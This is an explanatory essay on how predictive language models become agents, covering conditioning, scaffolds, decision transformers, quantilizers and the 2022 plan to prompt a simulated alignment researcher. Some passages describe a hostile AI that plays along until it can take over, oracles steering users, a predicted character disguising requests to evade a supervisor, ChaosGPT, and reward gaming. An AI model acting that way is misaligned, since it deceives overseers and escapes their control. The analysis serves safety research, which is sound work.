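# Turning Predictive AI Models into Agents: How It Is Done, What It Risks, and Whether to Wait for a Safe Predictor

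## What is a predictive model, and why did some researchers want to wait for a safe one?

A predictive model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as predictive models of text. Predictive models are also called generative models, because sampling from their predictions generates new text. A language model that has been trained only to predict text is called a base model. An agent is a system whose outputs are selected for the outcomes they bring about, either by past training or by a search at the time of use. A chess program is an agent within the game of chess, because it chooses moves based on the positions they lead to.

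People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have mostly worried about agents. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal could be hard to stop. A text predictor doesn't obviously pose that danger. Around 2022, several researchers hoped to use a strong enough predictor to do much of the work of solving alignment before anybody built a dangerous agent. But a strong predictor is also very useful for building agents.

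### Training on the next word

Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model receives everything up to that point and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and charges a loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. For a text of T tokens the total is

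$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The program nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection.

Suppose that after a certain phrase one word follows 70% of the time and another word 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76, and one that gives the more common word a probability of 1 has an infinite loss the first time the other word appears. A model therefore minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in the data, so if people often get a fact wrong in writing, a good predictor will often get it wrong too. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or on what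 happens after somebody reads it.

Predicting varied text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the training data to the output of a camera. Events in the world lead people to write things on the internet, a program collects and filters some of that writing, and the model predicts the result. To do that well, it needs some representation of those events. The idea that language models work this way is a hypothesis. The paper also considers other possibilities, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent that seeks power, and then works out what one could do if the predictive hypothesis is right.

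### Conditioning, and how a predictor differs from an optimiser

To get text out of a predictor, a user supplies a prompt, a program samples a next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. This is conditioning: giving the model some information and sampling what it expects to go with it. By the ordinary rule of probability,

$$p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt, continuation})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

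Because of the division, the probabilities the model assigns to the continuations still add up to one even when the prompt is wildly improbable, and each continuation's share is proportional to its likelihood relative to the rest. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, the pseudonymous researcher Jozdien (2022) gives the example of a prompt introducing the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits Earth. A powerful predictor would work out how society would have changed by then, and even how long before impact the broadcast would have to go out if communications were going to fail.

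Conditioning on a future event can also change what we should believe about the present. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if we learn someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it is in the ground today. They add that a user can condition only on observations, which affects everything people hoped to do with such models. A prompt can contain a report that a diamond is in a vault, but the model may still put some probability on the report being false.

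In Jozdien's example, a predictor asked about a lot of paperclips will describe someone going to a shop to buy them. An optimiser, meaning a system that searches for the options that score highest on some objective, would look for the plan that yields the most paperclips. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that out of every million stories in which somebody obtains a lot of paperclips, all but one involve a shop or an office supplier, and the remaining one involves a machine that dismantles a city for the metal. A predictor would describe the machine about once in a million tries, while an optimiser that ranks the same stories by the number of paperclips would choose it every time.

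This protection weakens as requests become less ordinary. If the prompt mentions more paperclips than any shop could sell, that rules out shops, and the remaining possibilities may look a lot like the optimiser's answer. Decision transformers, predictors that people prompt with a high score, deliberately use this effect.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the standard way to train a model to be an agent. The model acts, a scoring procedure evaluates the result, and the training program makes behaviour that led to high scores more likely. In RL, the model's own actions determine what it learns from, whereas in next-word training the text is fixed in advance.

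The score is called the reward. Designers choose it as a stand-in for what they want, and it might be points in a game, a passed software test or a person's rating. It doesn't have to come at every step. According to Wolfe's *Agentic World Models*, most language-model agents get one reward for an entire run of actions, based on whether the run succeeded.

RL adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model already fits this definition, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. So a developer can start RL from a trained predictor and keep the knowledge in its weights.

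### Tools and oracles

The hope for an AI that only informs people is older than language models. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "Oracle AI" for a superintelligent system that can act only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined methods of controlling such a system and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. One reason is that an oracle with a goal, such as giving correct answers, can use its answers to pursue that goal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, mentions answers that steer users towards easy questions or make the world easier to predict. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which he considered different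 from an oracle. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best, and has no goal of its own that would be served by tricking the driver. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person. He expected that a generally intelligent tool could help so much with the safety problem that earlier theory on the subject would become moot.

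Karnofsky's tool still searches for the best action, and only one instruction at the end separates it from an agent. A systems administrator commented under Karnofsky's post that in ordinary office automation he routinely writes a program to answer a question and, once it is reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Another reader, commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, expected the technology for general tools and general agents to arrive together. Karnofsky had already conceded that people might build agents in a race for power. He thought the right response was to stop them with security measures, since anyone reckless enough to launch such an agent would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals.

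### The plan of 2022

Language models gave the old hope for a safe predictor a new form, because a next-word predictor does not search for a best action unless searching is part of predicting. The pseudonymous writer janus made this the centre of an influential account. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* retells it, earlier writers had expected an AI to pursue a built-in goal, carry out orders or answer questions, and janus argued that OpenAI's GPT models did none of these by nature and were instead simulators. On this view, the trained model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that obey those laws. The laws of physics govern people with good and bad aims but have no aims themselves. Similarly, a predictor can produce text from agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Hubinger and colleagues judged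 that claim "basically right".

If a predictor can simulate anybody, it might simulate an excellent alignment researcher. Jozdien credits janus with this strategy and argues that the training data contain the information needed to simulate such a researcher, which the right prompt could extract. Hubinger and colleagues later called careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They thought that because the prediction objective is so simple, training on it was more likely than training on other objectives to produce a model that pursues only its training objective. Hubinger mentored Jozdien's project, so the two endorsements are not independent.

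In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn wrote prompts for the plan. One introduces "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and continues as an interview with her. Jermyn recognized that the model might be simulating any of several Alices: a capable researcher, a human who overrates herself, or a hostile AI that plays along until it can take over. To make the overconfident human less likely, he added 132 mathematical theorems that Alice had proved. He then added 47 open problems with machine-checked solutions, to reach beyond known human ability. To expose a hostile AI, he proposed describing a world in which an AI that cared nothing for people would gain by revealing itself. He admitted that this bait would miss an AI that did its harm subtly.

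Jermyn's more ambitious prompt describes a history in which humanity, in 2000, bans research on more capable machine learning, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and begins to spend 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000 researchers finish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and others spend another century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so the model would continue by writing the textbook. Jermyn suggested sampling many such textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. He said the approach relies heavily on the assumption that the model stays accurate however strange the condition is. Asking for a very unlikely good outcome may also lead a predictor to predict the output of a manipulative AI, a danger known as simulation risk.

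The models of the time were far from this. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by writing that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is probably a fair prediction of what a document with that title would say. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that it had a full solution but gave only generalities. They could not tell whether this was the best the model could do. They had also used a version further trained on human feedback, so the test is weaker evidence about pure predictors. It still shows the difficulty, which is that a predictor writes what the likely author would write. If nobody alive could solve the problem, a faithful prediction of today's researchers will not solve it either.

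A reader of Jozdien's post worried that a superhuman alignment researcher is a very new context for the model, where its output might stop resembling human thought in any useful way. Jozdien replied that, in what he admitted was limited experience with GPT-3, bigger models seemed to depend less on the exact phrasing of a prompt. That is some evidence about phrasing, but I wouldn't apply it to minds that never appeared in the training data.

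### Jozdien's warning about waiting

The full version of the plan needed a much better predictor than any that existed in 2022, so it meant waiting. Jozdien acknowledged in the same post that by the time a model can easily produce the research when prompted directly, catastrophe might already be more likely. Research labs could reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) through RL. They could also use generative models as parts of agents or convert them into optimisers, and he cited decision transformers as early work of that kind. The chance that someone else builds a catastrophic AI while the careful party waits is known as timeout risk.

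A lab trying to reach AGI by RL alone uses a separate technology, and labs building predictors might still succeed first. Turning predictors into agents is a worse problem for the plan because it uses the predictor itself. Each improvement that brings the simulated researcher closer also gives every other lab with a similar model a better starting point for an agent, so faster progress in prediction does not by itself give the plan more time.

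Jozdien described two worlds in which the plan could matter a lot. In one, large language models stay so far ahead that developers of RL agents cannot compete, and a very powerful predictor solves alignment directly. He thought this unlikely, partly because RL research was already producing exciting results and partly because he saw no clear line between RL and language model research. In the other, existing or slightly better models speed up alignment research noticeably, even if only by criticising ideas and expanding drafts. This would involve much less waiting, and he expected the weaker models to pose fewer of the dangers.

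How bad conversion is for the plan depends on how close predictors and optimisers are in the space of possible network weights, which a model moves through during training. If they are close, RL on a sufficiently powerful language model might directly yield an optimiser. Jozdien did not think this had to be true and said he had no strong opinion. The two seemed far apart to him at first glance, but he didn't consider the arguments for that strong. He suggested deliberately turning a large language model into an agent with RL and watching what changes inside it.

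The industry has since moved heavily toward RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that the leading labs were concentrating on increasing the computing power used for RL, and that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. So language models did stay dominant, as in the first of Jozdien's worlds, but as the starting point for RL.

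The case for waiting requires a period when a predictor is already good enough to help solve alignment and nobody has yet turned an equally strong one into a dangerous agent. Whether there will be such a period depends on how conversion works and how much skill, data and computing power each method takes.

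## Can a predictive model act as an agent without further training?

A developer can turn a predictive model into an agent without changing its weights. This takes ordinary code, called a scaffold or harness, that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its outputs. One kind of scaffold has the model predict what a character with a goal would do next, then takes that action. Another has the model predict the outcome of each of many plans, then carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome. Neither requires the model to have goals of its own, but base models used this way are much less reliable than models trained to act.

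### Acting out a predicted character

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how this works with a language model that has learned only to predict human text. The scaffold puts a goal into the prompt at every step, and the model outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. The loop runs as follows:

1. **Observe.** The scaffold collects the latest information from the environment, such as a web page or an error message.
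2. **Prompt.** It assembles a text with the goal, the available commands and the record of everything so far.
3. **Sample.** The model predicts how the text continues, up to the end of the next command.
4. **Execute.** The scaffold finds the command in the model's output and runs it.
5. **Append.** It adds the command and its result to the record and starts again, until the model outputs a command to finish or the loop reaches a step limit.

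Suppose the goal is to repair a program, and the record shows a programmer who has just found the faulty file. A likely next line is a command to open it. If the model kept predicting after that, it would invent the file's contents and base the rest of the session on them. The scaffold instead stops the model at the end of the command, opens the file, and pastes its real contents into the record for the model to continue from.

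In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this loop around PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without changing its weights. The prompt included a few records of people solving similar tasks. The model could also output "thoughts", free text that does not affect the environment but stays in the prompt and so influences later actions. A thought might split the goal into steps or note which step comes next.

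Yao and colleagues tested the loop on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With the best of six prompts, the model succeeded in 71% of games. Without the thoughts, it succeeded in 45% at best, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task succeeded in 37%. On WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real products, the model using the loop bought an item that fully met the instructions 40% of the time, compared with 29% for a system trained with human examples and reinforcement learning, and 60% for human experts. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The researchers suspected this happened because their sampling method always chose the most likely token.

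AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in 2023, made such loops famous. A user typed in a role and an objective, and the program had GPT-4 divide the objective into subtasks, browse the web and manage files. It too was prone to repeating itself endlessly. Just by changing the prompt, one user gave it the objective of destroying humanity, and the resulting "ChaosGPT" reportedly researched nuclear weapons and tweeted disparagingly about humankind. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so AutoGPT is weaker evidence about pure predictors than the PaLM experiments.

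A character in a predicted text may not have a very stable goal. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. The model produces answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object, so if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different one. A scaffold can make a goal more stable by repeating it in every prompt. Like janus, Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no agency of its own, but they add that once role-played actions have real effects, such as sending email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot".

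The model's commands tend to serve the goal, even though nothing in this loop compares outcomes, because people chose many of the actions in the training data for their effects and the model predicts similar actions. Feedback also helps, because when a command fails, the error message enters the record. A competent person would then try something else, so a good predictor will predict a different command.

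### Choosing among plans with an honest predictor

A plan selector does compare outcomes. The scaffold collects a set A of candidate plans, perhaps by sampling them from the same model. For each plan a, it asks the predictor what would happen, scores the predicted outcome with a function U that the developer wrote, and carries out

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,]$$

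The predictor never needs to be given the goal. It can answer every question as accurately as possible while a few lines of ordinary code choose actions.

Choosing the highest forecast also creates a bias. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all with a true value of 0, and the predictor estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the scaffold picks the largest. The expected value of the largest of n such estimates is

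$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that one estimate falls below z. For 1,000 plans this comes to about 3.2, so the winning plan looks worth 3.2 and is worth nothing. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. With three options, as in the example from their paper that the reference article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, the winner looks worth 0.85. With a million it would look worth about 4.9.

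In that example the search gains nothing, because all the plans are equally worthless. If the true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. On average, the highest of 1,000 estimates is then about 4.6, while the true value of that plan is about 2.3. So the search finds a plan far better than a typical one, but overestimates its value by about 2.3.

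The bias gets worse if the predictor is less accurate for some plans than for others. If all the plans again have a true value of 0, but 990 are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10 are strange, with errors of standard deviation 5, then one of the strange plans will have the highest predicted value about 95% of the time. A search over a predictor therefore tends to select the plans whose values it predicts least accurately. Bengio and colleagues warn of "false treasures", which an optimiser finds in an overconfident model but which don't exist in reality.

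*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains a standard correction, which is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. If true values have variance τ² around 0 and errors have variance σ², this multiplies each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the example where both variances are 1, that halves the winner's 4.6 to the correct 2.3. With unequal errors, the correction also changes the ranking, because it shrinks the estimates for strange plans the most. But it requires knowing how large the errors are, and for plans unlike anything in the data, that may be as hard as forecasting the outcome. Asking the same predictor to check the winner doesn't help, because it will repeat the error that made the plan win.

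### Is the predictor itself an agent?

Bengio and colleagues distinguish agents from predictors by whether they prefer some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to assign accurate probabilities to categories has no such preference. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If people then label its outputs as moves instead of ratings, the classifier becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

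A defender of the distinction replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. An agent's outputs therefore have to depend on how people will respond, while an oracle's answers depend only on something like truth, whatever people do with them. The defender accepted that a feedback loop with the environment could turn an oracle into a dangerous agent, but thought that merely asking it for a plan was much less worrying.

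The chess example is a small plan selector, with legal moves as the plans. Relabelling alone doesn't quite make a player, because some code must still play the top-rated move, the same small step that separates Karnofsky's tool from an agent. Changing that code to play the lowest-rated move would make the program lose, but the classifier would give the same ratings as before. If RL had trained the model to win inside the changed program, the model would have learned to give good moves low ratings. The example supports both the defender's claim about the classifier and the critic's claim about the whole program, which chooses moves for their effects whether or not any single part does.

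The defender's argument works less well when the model predicts what a character would do. Suppose the character is a determined fundraiser, and the prompt mentions that a supervisor will block any request for more money. An accurate prediction may well be a request that disguises its purpose. The model is still only predicting, but its output depends on how people will respond, as a real agent's would. An oracle that reports facts avoids this problem unless it is asked what an agent would do.

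Whether plans are safer than feedback loops depends on where the plan comes from. One sample from the predictor is a typical plan for the author in the prompt, and a person can read it before acting. The best of 1,000 candidates has been strongly selected for its predicted effects before there is any feedback from the world. If U leaves out something people care about, the selection will ignore it too. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then simply installing it. The oracle's lack of a goal makes little difference to a user who does that.

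The defender set aside one exception, self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues mention that an election forecast can influence the election. Several different forecasts might each come true if published. Accuracy alone then doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, so it in effect chooses among them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI, the non-agentic system they propose, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. This is one reason they want a second copy of the system to screen the questions and answers.

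### How much a scaffold adds to fixed weights

Most measurements use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. Most of the models compared had further training after learning to predict text, so the results show how much the choice of scaffold affects a given model's performance but provide little evidence about base models.

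The choice of scaffold mattered a great deal for older models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared public results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in nine scaffolds, and the scores ranged from 34% to 63%. Across all models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between best and worst was 15.6 percentage points. Some of that gap is noise or unrecorded changes, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The gap can nearly vanish with a stronger model. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in the much more complex OpenHands.

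*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimates that, across 166 public runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in agents' ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, although the scaffold's share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

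A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in each of three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use than on success. One model, Kimi K3, used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

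Coding may be an unusually easy case. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with wide uncertainty. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models on simulated computer tasks with and without a scaffold that added planning and self-checking. Without it, the models chose each action directly from the screen. On the easiest tasks, the scaffold roughly doubled the success rates of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

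More structure can also make a model perform worse. In a small test of 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the ReAct format gave the worst results of four scaffolds for all three models. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate between 40% and 67%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that scaffolds also change how models approach tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 read results from images in 3% of cases in one scaffold and 62% in another.

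These studies compare scaffolds with one another, and none tests a model without the loop. A model with no scaffold cannot open a file or run a test, so it would score close to zero on these tasks. The small differences among coding scaffolds therefore suggest that a very simple loop already provides most of what a strong model needs to act.

### Base models in the loop

Standard scaffolds assume a model that follows instructions, which base models don't do reliably, so *APTBench* (2025) tested the agent potential of base models with fixed questions instead of live tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six base models in live loops. To help the models, they wrote the record in a format resembling the logs that models see in training. They also began each task with three steps from an instruction-following model, after checking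 that these steps didn't reveal the solution. If a model repeated an action or tried to finish without changing any code, they gave it one hint. On a sample of 100 tasks, one model solved 33% with the best format and 4% with JSON, a rigid data format common in software.

On SWE-bench Verified, the base models solved between 4% and 39% of problems on a single attempt. Qin and colleagues compared two of them with their post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a product. The figures are percentages of attempts.

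| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34 | 49 | 38 | 74 |
| Tested its changes | 86 | 97 | 77 | 100 |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32 | 64 | 28 | 57 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 21 | 52 | 27 | 89 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 23 | 13 | 35 | 2 |

The post-trained versions ran in an ordinary scaffold without the extra help, so the comparison isn't exact. It still shows that the base models could already do much of the work and were worst at recovering from failure and finishing.

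A modern base model's training data may also include many examples of agents. Qin and colleagues tested their own model at several stages of next-word training. Before the training data included any records of agents at work, the model solved 10% of the problems. After a stage that added such records and also increased the length of text it could handle at once, it solved 27%. The effects of these two simultaneous changes are hard to separate, but a model can evidently get much better at acting while still being trained only to predict.

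The base models were also inconsistent. MiMo's base model solved 59% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight. A scaffold that could identify a successful attempt among the eight would raise its score from 38% to 59% without further training. This would again be plan selection, but based on the results of real attempts instead of forecasts.

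## How does asking for a high score turn a predictor into a decision-maker?

Picking the best of eight attempts means making all eight, but a developer can avoid most of that work by training a predictor on records that include scores. The user then prompts it with a high score, and a program carries out the actions it predicts. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind. The model can make good decisions without reinforcement learning, provided that the records contain good behaviour and luck has little effect on the scores.

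### Predicting the actions that go with a score

A decision transformer learns from records of somebody or something acting, such as a program playing a video game. Each record lists the situation s, the action a and the reward r at every step. The sum of all the rewards is the return. Chen and colleagues replaced each reward with the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

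$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

A record then becomes the sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂ and so on. A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, reads the most recent steps and predicts the next action. When the actions come from a fixed menu, such as joystick moves, the loss is the one for next-word prediction, except that only the actions count:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \dots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

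This loss does not favour high scores. Predicting the next move of a player who went on to do badly counts for as much as predicting the next move of a champion. The preference for high scores comes in only when somebody uses the model:

1. The user chooses a target return, for example 90, and the program enters it together with the starting situation.
2. The model predicts the action that would come next in a record with that return.
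3. The program carries out the action and observes the reward and the new situation.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, so a reward of 20 leaves 70. It adds the new target and situation to the sequence and goes back to step 2.

Bayes' rule shows what the target does. If β(a|s) is how often the players in the records chose action a in situation s, a perfect predictor gives

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}$$

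Suppose 10% of the recorded players opened a certain door, and 40% of those players finished with 100 points, compared with 5% of players overall. Asking the model for 100 points then multiplies the probability that it opens the door by eight, from 10% to 80%. Its actions now depend on what similar actions led to in the past. That makes the model and its target together an agent, even though the model was trained only to predict and never compares opening the door with leaving it shut.

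A return is only one possible condition. *RvS* (2021) describes a general form of this method in which the model can also learn to predict the actions that lead to a chosen goal state.

### What the method achieved in 2021 and 2022

The clearest demonstration used records of random behaviour. In a small grid world called Key-to-Door, an agent gets a reward only if it picks up a key in the first room and then reaches a door in the last. Acting at random succeeds about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 10,000 random episodes, and when they asked it for success, it succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts. A model that imitated all the episodes succeeded in 1.6%, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard RL method that estimates the future reward of each action from fixed data, succeeded in 13.3%. Imitating only the successful episodes did about as well as the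 decision transformer, at 95.1%, so in this case asking for success amounted to copying the random episodes that happened to succeed.

On more realistic tasks, the decision transformer did about as well as the RL methods of the time. In four Atari games, on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional player is 100, it scored 268 in Breakout (CQL scored 211), 106 in Pong (112), 15 in Qbert (104) and 2.5 in Seaquest (1.7). On nine datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, it averaged 75% of an expert's score, compared with 64% for CQL and 46% for plain imitation.

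Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10% of the data. With plenty of data, this worked about as well as the decision transformer. With the much smaller Atari dataset, it did far worse, scoring 29 in Breakout, presumably because the decision transformer could also learn how the game works from mediocre play.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on records of a learning program playing 41 Atari games at every stage from beginner to expert. The model's typical score was 126% of a human player's, compared with 101% in its training data. In 31 of the 41 games, it beat a similar model that only imitated the records, although separate specialist models for each game were still better. Performance kept rising with model size over the range tested, from 10 million to 200 million parameters.

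### How high should the target be?

The simplest target is a fixed return that the user would be happy with. This makes the model something like a satisficer, a decision-maker that aims for a good enough result. Another option is a percentile, such as the level that only the best 5% of past attempts reached. If the model later learns from better attempts, this target rises.

Lee and colleagues instead had the model predict which returns were likely and then favoured the high ones. At each step, a program sampled a target from

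$$p'(R) \propto p(R)\,e^{\kappa R}$$

where κ sets how strongly the program favours high returns. This is much more aggressive. With κ = 1, a return 20 points above the usual one gets about 485 million times the weight, so it can win even if it is extremely rare in the data. The resulting distribution is also the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the original model.

The percentile target is close to an older proposal for limiting how hard an AI optimises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises Jessica Taylor's design for a quantilizer. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then samples from the best fraction q, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best tenth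 of ordinary behaviour.

This limits the harm from anything that the utility function leaves out. Every action in the best fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero (an action on the borderline falls in between). So for any action, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the designers may never have thought of. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

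If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most one time in 10,000. An optimiser has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action might be disastrous. The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful, but they need ordinary behaviour to be safe.

The bound weakens as the task gets harder. If ordinary people would find a good enough plan only once in a trillion tries, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound allows the expected harm to grow a trillionfold. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. An agent that quantilizes ten successive actions separately, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely. The factor is still only ten for harm that a single action causes by itself, but a harmful plan may need the whole sequence. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers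 behave poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, with an algorithm that finds the right policy in a reasonable time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers by training models to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. In each of three games, the score differed from what the designer wanted. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The RL agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the RL agents at the real task in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey also proved that the guarantee depends on the direction of the score's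 errors. If the score can greatly underestimate how good an action is, either imitation or full optimisation has a better worst case than quantilization.

A decision transformer can have part of the quantilizer's guarantee. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on an event with probability q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Asking for a return in the top 5% therefore makes any first action at most 20 times as likely as it was in the records. But a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, while a decision transformer gives more probability to actions that went with a high return in the records, even if some of those returns were due to luck.

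### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose one action always scores 5, and another scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble averages 1. If the recorded players chose each action half the time, every record with a score of 10 comes from the gamble. A perfect predictor asked for a score of 10 will therefore gamble every time. More data won't help, because it is already correct to predict that players who scored 10 had gambled.

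The table works this out for each way of setting the target.

| What the user asks for | Probability of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain imitation) | 50% | 3.0 |
| A payoff of 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| A payoff of 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| A payoff in the top 55% (5 or 10) | 9% | 4.6 |
| A payoff in the top 5% (10 only) | 100% | 1.0 |
| Exponential weighting, κ = 0.1 | 42% | 3.3 |
| Exponential weighting, κ = 1 | 94% | 1.3 |

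In this example, asking for a modest score works better than imitation, but asking for a high score does much worse. A true quantilizer with q = 0.5 would always choose the safe action, with its payoff of 5, because it ranks actions by their average payoff.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a decision transformer on a similar gamble. The best action always paid 1, but the model averaged −0.02 even with its best target. They proved that a return-conditioned model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how the environment responded to the actions. A payoff of 10 in the gamble fails this condition because a player who gets it must have been lucky. They pointed out that the usual test tasks, Atari games and simulated robots, had hidden the problem because they involve little or no chance. Conversation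 and driving both involve a lot of chance.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups the records by what the player did, regardless of luck, and replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the gamble, the two actions would form separate groups with average returns of 5 and 1, so asking for 5 would be a user's best choice. ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0 in their gambling task. It also beat the decision transformer in the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57) and in Connect Four against a partly random opponent (0.99 against 0.80).

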